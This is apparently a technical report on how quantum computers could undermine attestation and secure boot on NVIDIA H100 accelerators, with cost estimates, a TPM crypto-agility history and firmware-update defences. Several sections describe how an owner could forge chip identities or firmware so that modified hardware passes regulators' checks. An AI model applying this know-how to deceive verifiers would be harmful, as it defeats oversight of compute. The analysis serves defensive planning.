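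The list has to identify each chip's public key, most simply by a hash. The verifier cannot rely on the dates in the certificates, because a forger can write any date. Serial numbers are not enough either, because a forger could issue a second certificate with a genuine chip's number and a new key. At 48 bytes per hash, a list of ten million chips takes up 480 megabytes. The verifier can keep its own copy or check a post-quantum signature on a published one.

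NVIDIA is best placed to make such a list because it already has the public keys. A regulator could build its own from the certificates that chips present to it, but that would miss any chip whose owner had never presented it. The regulator's list could also include certificates for invented chips if somebody had secretly broken an issuing key before the cut-off. Factory records avoid this risk because they do not depend on the signatures.

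The list helps a regulator a lot in accounting for 10,000 chips, because an owner who wants to fake all of them must break 10,000 keys. It does very little for a customer who is about to upload a secret model, since an attacker who breaks just one key on the list can steal the model.

Sampling also weakens the list. Suppose a regulator picks 20 of the 10,000 chips at random and gives the owner a day to reply. If the owner can break a key in an hour, it can wait to learn which chips the regulator picked and then break only those 20 keys. With a deadline of a few seconds, the owner would have to break all 10,000 keys in advance.

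Some evidence about a chip does not involve the vendor's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences in a GPU's memory system to identify the physical device, and adds a check on its network location. A program pretending to be a GPU would have to imitate those timings. However, the method is meant for ordinary cloud tenants. An owner who controls the host might be able to relay the test to a real GPU elsewhere, so the method could supplement a frozen list but hardly replace one.

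### The cost of one key

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer combines many of them into each error-corrected logical qubit. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations on three logical qubits.

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated what a superconducting quantum computer would need to recover a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. One of their circuits uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Allowing 15 microseconds per gate, they estimate that it would run in about 18 minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. They kept their circuits secret but published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. Three months later, Schrottenloher published circuits of about the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), so anyone can now check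 the gate count.

Also in March, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied Google's circuits to a machine made of single atoms held in place by lasers. Such a machine needs far fewer physical qubits because it can move atoms around, which allows more compact error correction, but each error-correction cycle takes about a millisecond instead of a microsecond. With about 26,000 qubits, breaking one key would take an estimated 10 days, assuming the machine can perform up to 130 Toffoli gates at once. Without this parallelism, a machine with about 12,000 qubits would take 264 days.

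Neither machine exists. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Google's best processor has 105 qubits, and the largest atom array has 6,100 but has not yet computed anything. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, says in the same article that the smallest atomic design mostly combines pieces that laboratories have shown to work separately, while the 10-day version depends on more speculative advances.

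Both estimates are for 256-bit curves, and the H100 uses P-384. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, give a qubit count for both sizes in their own design: 1,333 logical qubits at 256 bits and 1,973 at 384. They do not give a running time, but the number of gates in their design grows as the cube of the key length *n*. The algorithm performs a number of point additions proportional to *n*, and each one takes about *n*² gates. Going from 256 to 384 bits therefore multiplies the gates by

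(384 / 256)³ = 1.5³ ≈ 3.4.

By this rule, breaking one P-384 key takes about an hour on Google's machine and 34 days on the atomic one, and each machine needs about one and a half times as many qubits. The atomic machine might be somewhat faster, because its fast design adds numbers with a parallel circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With enough extra qubits, the time would therefore rise more slowly than the gate count.

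Two later papers estimate the qubits and time needed. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the company IonQ, gives 19,397 trapped-ion qubits and 25.7 days per attempt. An attempt succeeds 63% of the time, so the average is about 41 days per key. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the company Alice & Bob, gives about 30,000 qubits and only an hour. These superconducting "cat" qubits suppress one of the two main types of error, which reduces the overhead of error correction.

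Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a small machine need not be slow, but they assume that the suppressed errors, called bit flips, never happen. Even their smallest benchmark problem needs qubits that last about two months between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured.

### One issuing key against 10,000 device keys

The table applies the cube rule to all four machines. It assumes a single machine running continuously and treats each key as a separate job.

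| Estimate | Physical qubits (256-bit key) | One 256-bit key | One P-384 issuing key | 10,000 P-384 device keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 minutes | 1 hour | 1.2 years |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, cat qubits | 30,000 | 1 hour | 3.5 hours | 4 years |
| Cain and colleagues, neutral atoms | 26,000 | 10 days | 34 days | 920 years |
| Häner and colleagues, trapped ions | 19,397 | 41 days | 4.5 months | 3,800 years |

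If the first working machine is slow, like the atomic machine, a frozen list leaves an attacker no realistic way to fake a large fleet, though they could still impersonate about ten chosen chips a year. If the first machine is fast, the list delays the attacker by about a year, or six weeks with ten such machines.

The one-year figure is also uncertain. Google's circuits are for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses, whose prime allows arithmetic with unusually few gates. Schrottenloher's circuits for arbitrary primes need about 1.5 times as many gates, though the increase may be smaller for P-384, whose prime also has a special form. The circuits keep improving, and by September Häner and colleagues had reduced the gate count for secp256k1 from 70 million to 40 million. This reduction roughly cancels the increase from using a different prime.

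Breaking many keys together saves more. Half of the computation depends only on the curve, so a machine can do it before the target key is known. Babbush and colleagues describe a technique that reuses this half for nine keys in a single execution. At best, nine keys would then take as long as five, which brings 10,000 keys down from 14 months to about 8. They adopted the method of Litinski (2023), *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key*, which gets much larger savings by also sharing the most demanding arithmetic between keys. Litinski's design needs about 200 million gates for a single key but only 50 million per key in a batch. Batching needs more memory, and in Google's version a batch of nine needs about 27,000 logical qubits.

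Other techniques favour an attack on the issuing key. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the recovery of one secp256k1 key into 102 shorter runs. Measured as qubits multiplied by gates, each run is 3.87 times smaller than the single run of Häner and colleagues, so the machine can tolerate more errors, but the total work rises almost ninefold. Some of the gain comes from symmetries that P-384 lacks, though an older and more general method still shrinks the largest run 2.81 times. An attacker with a barely adequate machine might accept the extra work for one issuing key, but not for 10,000 device keys.

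The firmware signing key should take the longest to break. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), a 256-bit elliptic-curve key can be broken sooner than RSA-2048 on every architecture with published estimates. On cat qubits, the elliptic-curve key takes an hour and RSA-2048 takes three days. The order should be the same for P-384 and RSA-3072, which are 50% longer. The cube rule gives about three and a half hours for P-384 and eleven days for RSA-3072.

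Forging firmware signed with RSA-3072 and forging a chip identity based on P-384 require quantum computers of similar size. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher (2026) cite an estimate of 2,043 logical qubits for RSA-3072, close to Luo and colleagues' figure for P-384. The RSA computation is much longer, so the machine must run for longer without an error. An early quantum computer might therefore be able to forge a chip's identity but not its firmware. That gap may be short, and an attacker who breaks the firmware key after a few weeks of computation can forge firmware for a whole generation of chips.

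### A genuine chip running forged firmware

An owner who wants real accelerators to pass attestation while running modified firmware can forge a firmware signature, load the patched firmware, and have it put NVIDIA's expected hashes in every report. A forged identity alone is not enough, because the restriction the owner wants to remove is in the real chip's firmware. The attack works only if no code that ran earlier has recorded the patched firmware's true hash.

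Layered key derivation is meant to catch forged firmware. NVIDIA, for example, puts a firmware hash in a BlueField-3 card's L5 certificate. If the boot ROM computes that hash before the firmware starts, forged firmware can misreport everything that loads later but can't change its own hash. The verifier must still compare the hash with a known good value, because all the signatures are genuine.

This protection lasts only until the chip's elliptic-curve keys are broken. An owner who can break RSA-3072 can almost certainly break P-384 too, and can then recover the chip's identity key and sign a certificate with the right hash. The modified chip then passes every check. The owner has to break one identity key per chip, or just a single issuing key if the verifier has no frozen list.

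Attestation may be easier to fool on the H100. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives its attestation key from firmware measurements only after the GSP's first code has loaded, when the FSP's firmware is already running. If something below the FSP's firmware measures it, and that measurement goes into the key, forged firmware will change the key and a careful verifier will notice. But if the FSP's firmware supplies the measurements, a forged version could supply the same values as the genuine firmware, get the same key and sign a report that shows no tampering.

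NVIDIA has not published enough to settle which is true. In the bad case, one broken RSA key would defeat attestation on every H100, without further work on each chip. A frozen list would not help, because every chip would be genuine and on the list.

An attacker could also leave the measurements alone and forge the reference values that the verifier compares them with. NVIDIA signs these values under separate certificate chains. For its newer manifest format, CoRIM, NVIDIA describes a three-level chain with a root and product-specific authorities beneath it. Whoever breaks a key in that chain can publish a manifest that lists the forged firmware as approved. The chip then reports the true hash, and the verifier accepts it. A verifier can prevent this for existing firmware by keeping a copy of the reference values from before Q-day. For later releases, it needs manifests with post-quantum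 signatures.

### Old reports in a later dispute

A regulator might collect attestation reports in 2028 and need them as evidence in 2036, with Q-day in between. The regulator can trust its own copies, but it may struggle to convince a court or a treaty partner that they are genuine, because by then it could have forged them. An honest operator has the same problem if it needs its old reports to prove that it complied.

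The signature is good evidence only if somebody can show that the report existed before anyone could forge the signature. To make this possible, the regulator hashes all the reports it receives each day and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. It publishes that hash somewhere neither side can alter, such as a printed gazette or several independent archives. Hourly reports from 10,000 chips come to 240,000 a day, and proving that any one of them was in the batch takes 18 further hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes each. Shor's algorithm does not help anyone fit a new report to an old published hash.

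This fixes the latest date the report could have been made. To fix the earliest date, the verifier can base its challenge on a public random value that nobody could have predicted, such as one from a service that publishes random numbers every minute. Together, the two dates show that the report was made within a short period.

The archive must hold the certificate chain, the revocation server's response and the reference values as well as the report. A later reader will need all of them, and they rely on signatures that may be forgeable by then. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what its verification result records about each certificate chain, including the expiry date, the revocation status and whether the server's response was valid. That summary is useful, but it is only NVIDIA's account of the checks, so the regulator should also archive the raw evidence and include all of it in the daily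 hash.

A timestamp cannot show that the key was still safe on that day. A government that builds the first large quantum computer may keep it secret, and an operator who wants to disown an old report could claim that someone had already broken its key. Public estimates may also become less informative. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urges other research teams to withhold the details of their attacks, as Google did. A report from 2027 will therefore be harder to dispute than one from the last year before a publicly known Q-day.

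The operator can strengthen the later reports by signing each day's batch with its own post-quantum key when it submits them. That signature stops the operator from denying that it sent the reports, but it does not prove that the chips were real. All of this has to happen before Q-day, because nobody can add a trustworthy timestamp afterwards.

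## What crypto-agility requires: from TPM 1.2 to TPM 2.0

In 2005 cryptographers found a weakness in SHA-1, the hash function used throughout the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is the security chip in most servers and PCs. It holds keys, records measurements of the start-up software and signs attestation reports. More than a billion chips eventually used version 1.2 of the TPM specification, which had no way to switch them to a different hash, so the standards body had to write a new specification, TPM 2.0. The redesign shows which parts of a chip must be replaceable for its algorithms to be changed.

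### How TPM 1.2 depended on SHA-1

A TPM keeps measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). In version 1.2 each register is 20 bytes long, the length of a SHA-1 digest. Software cannot write a value straight into a register. It sends a measurement *m*, and the TPM hashes the register's old value together with *m*:

new value = SHA-1(old value ‖ *m*).

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. To attest, the TPM signs a 48-byte structure containing a 4-byte version number, four fixed letters, a 20-byte hash of the chosen registers and the verifier's 20-byte random number. A 32-byte SHA-256 digest does not fit in the 20-byte hash field, and the structure has no field that identifies which hash function the chip used.

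Stored keys were a further obstacle. *History of the TPM* (Arthur and Challener, 2015), an account co-written by a former co-chair of the specification committee, explains that the designers left out bulk encryption to save money and avoid export problems. The TPM instead encrypted each key with a single RSA-2048 operation before the computer saved it to disk. One such operation handles 256 bytes, or 214 after padding. A stored RSA key took up 193 bytes: 1 byte for its type, three SHA-1-sized fields of 20 bytes, and 132 bytes for the private key and its length. With SHA-256-sized fields, the total would be

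1 + (3 × 32) + 132 = 229 bytes,

which is 15 bytes too many. Splitting the data over several RSA operations would have been slow, and a longer RSA key would have made the chip slower and more expensive.

A new hash therefore required new data structures, a new way to encrypt keys and new commands. Version 1.2 could still run software written for version 1.1b, but TPM 2.0 is not backward compatible.

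### What the SHA-1 collisions endangered

The 2005 attack reduced the work of finding a SHA-1 collision, a pair of different inputs with the same digest, from the expected 2⁸⁰ steps to about 2⁶⁹. Nobody produced an actual collision until February 2017, and doing so took 6,610 years of processor time, according to The Register's *'First ever' SHA-1 hash collision calculated* (2017).

In a collision attack, the attacker chooses both inputs. Someone who wants to pass off modified firmware as an existing release must match that release's fixed digest, which is much harder. Trial and error would take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, and the collision attacks do not help.

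In *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2*, the Trusted Computing Group checked every use of SHA-1 in the specification and found most of them safe. The chip usually adds a random value before hashing, so an attacker cannot prepare a collision in advance. The exception was a signing command that added a value from outside the chip. An attacker who controlled that value might have got the TPM to sign one message and then attached the signature to another.

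Attestation had a weakness that these precautions did not cover, and cryptographers discussed it in a mailing list thread, *TPM and SHA-1*, a few days after the 2017 collision. Gutmann (2017) wrote that the collision affected no version of the TPM, but he left open whether a more general collision attack could affect attestation. Hughes (2017) replied that it could if a firmware author colluded. The author would prepare a harmless and a malicious version of a program with the same digest, then submit the harmless one for review. Once the digest was on the list of known good values, the malicious version would also pass attestation. Laurie (2017) thought this difficult but possible. The two versions could differ in only a few bits, so the reviewed version would have to contain the inactive malicious code.

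The industry could replace its TPMs slowly because the weakness exposed only a few uses and exploiting it required an insider. Shor's algorithm would do far more damage, since it recovers the private key and lets an attacker sign anything.

### Algorithm identifiers, register banks and seeds

The committee's original task was only to make the hash replaceable. TPM 2.0 does this by putting a 16-bit number in front of each digest to identify the algorithm. SHA-256 is 11 and SHA-384 is 12. Keys and signatures carry such numbers too, so a new algorithm needs a new number in a published list instead of a new set of structures.

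A TPM 2.0 chip can also have several banks of registers, each with its own hash function. During a change from SHA-1 to SHA-256, the computer's firmware records every measurement in a bank for each. Old verifiers read the SHA-1 bank and updated verifiers read the SHA-256 bank, so they don't all have to switch at once. A chip with a single bank can still change its hash function, but then every verifier must switch at the same time.

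An optional command, TPM2_SetAlgorithmSet, switches the chip to a different set of algorithms, but only ones the chip already implements.

Identity keys posed a different problem, because a manufacturer does not know which algorithm each customer will want. *Basic Security Concepts*, another chapter of the same book, explains that the chip therefore derives keys for many algorithms from one large random number, the seed. This also works for algorithms that did not exist when the scheme was designed. *Full Release Overview*, by the software company wolfSSL, describes how its TPM implementation combines the seed with the label "MLDSA", using the same function that derives its RSA and elliptic-curve keys, and generates an ML-DSA key pair from the 32-byte result. A TPM's seed is thus the kind of device secret that Shor's algorithm cannot recover.

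### How long the change took

The Trusted Computing Group started work on the new specification soon after the 2005 attack. The earliest release listed on its *TPM 2.0 Library* page dates from March 2013, about eight years later. The first profile for PCs, which sets out what a PC's TPM must support, followed in January 2015. Manufacturers kept selling TPM 1.2 chips throughout.

Owners could convert some of the later TPM 1.2 chips to 2.0 by installing new firmware, if the computer's manufacturer supported it. PC makers including Dell and HP offered conversions for certain models. The conversion erased the chip's keys, so owners had to suspend disk encryption first and create new keys afterwards.

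Other chips had to stay on version 1.2. To get TPM 2.0, some owners could plug in a new TPM or turn on one built into the main processor, and the rest needed a new computer. Many had little reason to switch until 2021, when Microsoft required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11.

SHA-1 took even longer to disappear. TPM 2.0 chips continued to support it for older software. *Restrict usage of SHA-1* (Horáček, 2022) removed most of its uses from a Linux package for TPMs but still allowed it for PCRs. The newest PC profile, version 1.07, forbids it, about 21 years after the first serious attack.

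### Post-quantum TPMs in 2026

Version 185 of the TPM 2.0 library, the general specification on which the profiles are based, came out in March 2026 and added two post-quantum algorithms. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), ML-DSA can be used for attestation keys and ML-KEM for endorsement keys.

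An endorsement key is a TPM's version of a device identity key, but it usually decrypts messages instead of signing them. ML-KEM suits this role because it lets someone send a secret that only the holder of a private key can recover. The verifier, or a certificate authority acting for it, encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and names an attestation key in the same message. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both keys, so the released secret shows that the attestation key is in a genuine chip.

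The flexibility of TPM 2.0 only partly prepared it for post-quantum cryptography, although the Trusted Computing Group cited that flexibility in 2025 as evidence of preparation. The 2013 design had room for new algorithm numbers, but its signing command accepted a short digest, while ML-DSA processes the whole message. Version 185 therefore needed new commands that take a long message in pieces. The group's new *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* also enlarges the channel between the chip and the computer. Older software that sends a digest and expects a short signature must also change.

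Storage is another constraint. A draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) allows 8,000 bytes for one certificate with an ML-KEM-1024 key and an ML-DSA-87 signature. A TPM 1.2 chip usually had about 2 kilobytes of such storage in total. But private keys become smaller. The draft allows 32 bytes for an ML-DSA key, which is stored as its seed, compared with 3,072 bytes for an RSA-3072 key.

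Profile 1.07 requires both new algorithms. For signatures, a chip must support ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87, the middle and highest strengths. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) corrected an "or" in the published text that could have let a chip qualify with only the weakest version, ML-DSA-44. Buyers who follow the Cryptography Incident Review Group's advice to choose the highest level should still ask for ML-DSA-87 by name.

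### "PQC-ready" and "PQC-upgradable" chips

In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* defined two post-quantum cryptography (PQC) labels for buyers. A "PQC-ready" TPM already meets profile 1.07. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM does not meet it yet, but its owner can securely upgrade it in the field. The upgrade process must be quantum-safe.

Suppose a TPM has enough memory for ML-DSA but checks firmware updates with an RSA signature. The manufacturer can add working ML-DSA code today, but after Q-day, an attacker who recovers the manufacturer's RSA key can replace that code with firmware that leaks the chip's keys or signs false reports. The chip would support a post-quantum algorithm but still be vulnerable to a quantum computer, so it does not qualify as upgradable.

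The rule for ready chips is less clear. The draft profile requires every TPM to support firmware updates, but it does not specify which signature must protect them. A chip with RSA-protected updates could therefore count as ready even though it would fail the test for upgradable. Some manufacturers already do more than the draft requires. For example, Dataweek reports that Infineon's SLB 9672 protects its updates with XMSS, a hash-based signature. A buyer should ask about the update signature whichever label the chip has.

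For now the labels are also manufacturers' own claims, because the group has not yet opened certification against the new profile. The group also warns that a ready TPM does not make the rest of the computer ready. *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NVIDIA contributed to the profile, but the profile applies only to TPMs, not to a GPU's boot ROM or fuses.

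### Four levels of agility

The TPM's history suggests asking four separate questions about any chip, because a chip can be flexible in one respect and fixed in another.

The chip's commands and data structures must be able to identify a new algorithm and carry its keys and signatures. Those of TPM 1.2 could not accommodate even the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256, which makes the digest 12 bytes longer.

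The chip must have the code and memory to run the new algorithm, or an update must be able to add it. A flexible format does not guarantee this. The PC profile has required P-384 since its February 2020 version, yet most of the older TPMs that Garrett described lack it.

**Update verification.** Crypto-agility requires the signature check on new firmware to remain secure. An attacker who can forge that signature can install firmware that removes or subverts any algorithm an update adds.

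**Certified identity.** The chip must be able to obtain a new identity key, and someone trustworthy must be able to certify that the key belongs to that chip. After researchers found the ROCA flaw in Infineon's key generation in 2017, owners of affected TPMs needed new keys as well as new firmware. The draft profile lets a manufacturer supply post-quantum endorsement certificates through a field upgrade, with a note of the firmware version a chip needs to use them.

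| Level | TPM 1.2 | TPM 2.0 chips from before profile 1.07 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | Fixed for SHA-1 | Flexible for hashes, but needs new commands for ML-DSA | Flexible for attestation, too small for post-quantum signatures in the driver's boot message |
| Implemented algorithm | SHA-1 and RSA | SHA-2, RSA and elliptic curves; some chips may have room for more | P-384 for reports; new firmware could probably add ML-DSA |
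| Update verification | Depends on the manufacturer, usually RSA or elliptic-curve | Depends on the manufacturer, hash-based on some chips | Probably RSA-3072, fixed in the boot ROM |
| Certified identity | One RSA endorsement key | New keys from the seed, which need new certificates | Fused P-384 key; a new key may be possible if the chip has a separate secret |

The H100's message format is more flexible than TPM 1.2's, because SPDM lets the two sides negotiate algorithms. NVIDIA could probably add ML-DSA by updating the driver and the code that signs reports, but it has not said whether the processor that runs that code has enough memory for it.

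The H100 has trouble at the other two levels. If its boot ROM accepts only RSA-3072 signatures, the chip would fail the Trusted Computing Group's test for an upgradable TPM, however good its new firmware was. Its fused identity key also makes it less crypto-agile than a TPM 2.0 chip, which can derive a new key from its seed.

### The case against agility

Some cryptographers distrust agility because every additional algorithm brings more code to write, test and attack. TPM 2.0 began as a plan to change one hash function and became a complete redesign. According to Arthur and Challener, the committee also had long discussions about how users could tell which algorithms protected a key. A strong key stored on disk is only as safe as the key that encrypts it, so a user who checks only the stored key may overestimate its security.

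Having more than one register bank made a new kind of error possible, in which firmware fills one bank and leaves another empty. In 2021 Microsoft disclosed that its Surface Pro 3 tablet could leave the SHA-256 bank empty when both banks were active. Malware could then fill the empty bank with the measurements of a healthy computer and pass attestation.

Downgrade attacks are the more general danger. If two parties support both a strong and a weak algorithm, an attacker may be able to make them use the weak one. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites and browsers could still be made to use 512-bit keys, a leftover from US export rules of the 1990s. If an H100 gained an ML-DSA key but the verifier still accepted the old P-384 key as well, the chip's owner could forge a report with the old key after Q-day, without having to interfere with the connection.

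Defenders of agility can reply that replacing an algorithm does not require offering a choice of algorithms. A designer can give each version of a protocol one set of algorithms and retire that version when any of those algorithms fails. During a transition, a verifier can require both an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA signature on every report. An attacker must then forge both, so the old algorithm adds no weakness. A boot ROM can also require both signatures on firmware, but this takes more code and a longer signature, and the manufacturer must build it in from the start.

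The objection therefore justifies keeping the list of accepted algorithms short, but not fixing one algorithm in silicon. The Trusted Computing Group warns in *New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness* (2026) that device identities and attestation keys may need to stay secure for decades. Cryptographers published the first serious attack on SHA-1 when it was only ten years old.

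Agility also requires switching off the old algorithm. Profile 1.07 still requires a PQC-ready TPM to support RSA and P-256, so a verifier has to reject reports signed with them. It can do so by changing its policy on a date it announces in advance. NVIDIA can't do the same for firmware on an H100 whose boot ROM accepts only RSA-3072.

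## What a firmware update can repair above a fixed boot ROM

A firmware update can add a post-quantum signature check to a chip whose boot ROM supports only RSA or elliptic curves. Espressif's *Hybrid Secure Boot with Post-Quantum Verification on ESP32-Class Targets* (March 2026) describes a design for this and a prototype on the ESP32-C5, one of the company's inexpensive ESP32 microcontrollers, which are used in many connected devices.

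The boot ROM still uses a classical (RSA or elliptic-curve) signature to check the bootloader, the chip's first mutable firmware. The bootloader then runs the application, the device's main program, only if it has both a valid ML-DSA-65 signature and a valid ECDSA signature. The ML-DSA signature covers both the application and the ECDSA signature, so changing either one invalidates the ML-DSA signature.

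Even a small chip can run the extra signature check. At 80 MHz, the check takes about 68 milliseconds, compared with 7 for ECDSA, which has its own hardware. The prototype reserves 72 kilobytes of working memory for it, and the new signature block takes up 8 kilobytes of flash.

The new check does not protect the bootloader, whose code contains both the check and the trusted ML-DSA public key. An attacker who can forge the classical signature can write a bootloader with a different key or no ML-DSA check, and the ROM will run it.

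Three months later, Espressif (2026) disclosed a flaw that lets attackers do this without a quantum computer. The ROM's ECDSA check on the ESP32-C5 and three related chips can accept an invalid signature. The chips do not properly check that the two numbers in a signature lie within the required range. The ESP32-C5's ROM also fails to switch on the circuit that does the elliptic-curve arithmetic. Anyone who can write to the flash can therefore run their own bootloader. No software update can fix this, and Espressif plans to correct the ROM only in future versions of the chips.

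A slide deck had described broken signatures as a "recoverable disaster". Mclean (2025) objected, in the NIST mailing list thread *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that the software in almost every device depends on a ROM that nobody can update. For the same reason, D'Onghia and Lioy (*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, 2026) want post-quantum checks at the earliest possible stage of secure boot. They are right that an update cannot repair the first check, but an attacker still has to get a forged image to the ROM.

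### Installing the update before Q-day

While genuine firmware is running, it controls normal updates to the flash and can require a post-quantum signature on each one. Suppose a manufacturer ships such firmware in 2028 and Q-day comes in 2033. An attacker who then recovers the manufacturer's RSA key can sign a malicious image that the boot ROM would accept, but the 2028 firmware rejects the image before it is written to flash.

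The ESP32 flaw tests this argument on a small scale. Ordinary over-the-air updates remain safe on the affected chips because the running application checks their signatures with correct code. Espressif says an attacker needs access to the supply chain, or physical access and a way to write to the flash, to exploit it.

The same update is much less useful after Q-day. By then an attacker may already have installed forged firmware, which can falsely report that it has accepted the update and keep running unchanged.

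*Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* (2024), from zeroRISC, a company that works on open-source security chips, correctly says that the risk of attackers collecting data now and attacking it later applies to encrypted data and not to secure boot. Espressif nevertheless gives this risk to signed firmware as a different reason to hurry.

An update helps only if it reaches the first mutable firmware. This is difficult on the ESP32 because manufacturers install the bootloader at the factory and cannot update it over the air, according to Espressif's *Secure Boot v2* manual. The hybrid design is therefore mainly for new devices. H100 systems are easier to update. In one example from NVIDIA's *DGX H100 Firmware Update Guide*, a single command updates all the components in the GPU tray in about nine minutes.

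The protection lasts only if nobody can reinstall the old firmware, if nobody can write to the flash without going through the new firmware, and if the ROM has no recovery mode that bypasses the new firmware.

### Old firmware and version fuses

An old release is dangerous because its signature is genuine and it accepts updates that carry only a classical signature. An attacker who gets it running again can use it to install a forged image.

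Administrators can reinstall older firmware on NVIDIA's DGX systems. According to the DGX guide, they first set a "ForceUpdate" flag on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that manages the server. If the new firmware requires a post-quantum signature on every image, including downgrades, old releases will fail the check. NVIDIA must then avoid re-signing any old release that lacks this check.

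The old version may also still be on the board. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* describes external security controllers that keep two copies of their own firmware and two of the firmware they protect. An update overwrites the inactive copy. Once the new version has started successfully, the controller copies it over the old one, which can take a few minutes. NVIDIA's published measurements are for a board whose two copies match, so a verifier can tell when the old version is still there.

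Version fuses are a second barrier. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* explains how they work on its DRIVE processors for cars. Every image has a version number in its signed header, and the chip will not run an image whose number is lower than the one in its fuses. The counter that owners can raise is the number of fuses already set, so 32 fuses allow 32 increases. It can't use ordinary binary because going from 1 to 2 would mean clearing a bit, and nobody can reset a fuse. NVIDIA adds this count to a second counter, which it sets on the production line and which software cannot change.

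Version fuses stop an attacker from installing a genuine old release, but an attacker who can forge signatures can sign new firmware with a high enough version number to pass the check. DRIVE processors can also lock the fuses before the operating system starts, which prevents malware from raising the counter so high that genuine firmware no longer runs. Forged boot firmware would run before the lock, so it could still raise the counter.

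It is unclear how strictly the H100 blocks old firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that returning to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" for customers who use its Secure AI features with 1.8.0 or later. This could mean that fuses prevent the downgrade, or only that NVIDIA will not help if something goes wrong.

### Writing to the flash directly

Anyone with physical access to the board can connect a programmer to the flash chip and write to it without involving the GPU's firmware. Some flash chips can permanently lock part of their contents, but locking the boot firmware would also stop the manufacturer from fixing bugs in it.

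Flash encryption is a better defence because it still allows updates. An ESP32 can decrypt its flash with an AES key stored in fuses. If an attacker writes a forged bootloader without knowing that key, it decrypts to meaningless data and the chip will not start. AES remains secure after Q-day, so the encryption still protects the chip once the classical signature can be forged. Espressif recommends it against the ECDSA flaw, provided the manufacturer has also disabled the ROM's ability to write encrypted data. NVIDIA does not describe such encryption for the H100's boot firmware, and an update could not add it if the boot ROM has no code to decrypt the flash.

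H100 boards with an external controller have some protection. The controller also handles flash updates, according to the NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread, so a post-quantum check in the controller would protect the flash from outside the GPU.

The CEC1736 controllers on H100 boards have replaceable firmware, and Dell's *PowerEdge* support article about a failed update names an installer for them. NVIDIA could probably use a firmware update to add an LMS signature check, which is almost entirely hashing. Microchip lists SHA-512 among the CEC1736's hardware functions.

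The controller probably has the same weakness as the GPU. Its hardware supports RSA-4096 and ECDSA with P-384, but Microchip lists no post-quantum scheme. Microchip's similar MEC172x chips start from unchangeable ROM and use P-384. If the CEC1736 does the same, an attacker who breaks P-384 could replace the controller's firmware and remove the LMS check. Early quantum computers could break P-384 before they can break the RSA-3072 key that the GPU probably relies on. Microchip now sells a controller, the TS1800, that verifies ML-DSA and LMS signatures in hardware, but using it requires a new board.

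Some older cards have no controller, because NVIDIA sold versions of the A100 and five other Ampere cards without one during a chip shortage. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* says these cards keep secure boot and rollback protection but lose firmware attestation and key revocation. The GPU alone apparently could not revoke a signing key in that generation. The cards keep an option to disable in-band updates, which come from software on the server. Disabling them closes that route to an attacker who has taken over the server with malware but has no physical access to the board.

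### Recovery modes

A recovery mode lets the ROM load firmware from outside when the copy in flash is damaged. This is the most direct way around a check added by a firmware update, because the updated firmware never starts.

On the ESP32, the ROM's download mode accepts data over a serial cable. Manufacturers can restrict this mode or set a fuse that permanently disables it, which is the most secure option according to Espressif's manual. On a DRIVE processor, the ROM enters recovery mode whenever the first firmware fails the version check, so an attacker who can write an old image to the flash can trigger this mode. Microchip's *CEC173X-TFLX Real Time Platform Root of Trust Controller* (2024) data sheet lists "crisis recovery" over I2C, a two-wire connection on the circuit board. NVIDIA has not said which recovery modes remain open on the H100 or its controller.

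Closing them is risky because an interrupted update could then leave a board unable to start. If this happened once in every thousand updates, an operator updating 10,000 GPUs would lose ten. Keeping a second copy of the firmware reduces the risk, since the chip can fall back on the old copy until the new one has started.

### How far the update protects against each attacker

The attacker this update can stop is an outsider working over the network. After Q-day, the outsider can forge NVIDIA's signature on a firmware file but cannot install that file on a GPU that also requires a post-quantum signature. This protection works only if the operator has installed the update in time, replaced both copies of the firmware and closed the recovery modes. Even then, the outsider might find a bug in the running firmware that allows writing to the flash, or bribe a technician.

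Someone could install forged firmware on a board while it is outside the operator's control, in transit or under repair, and attestation can no longer reliably reveal it. The operator can rewrite the flash from a trusted copy before using the board, but that would not remove forged firmware from the external controller.

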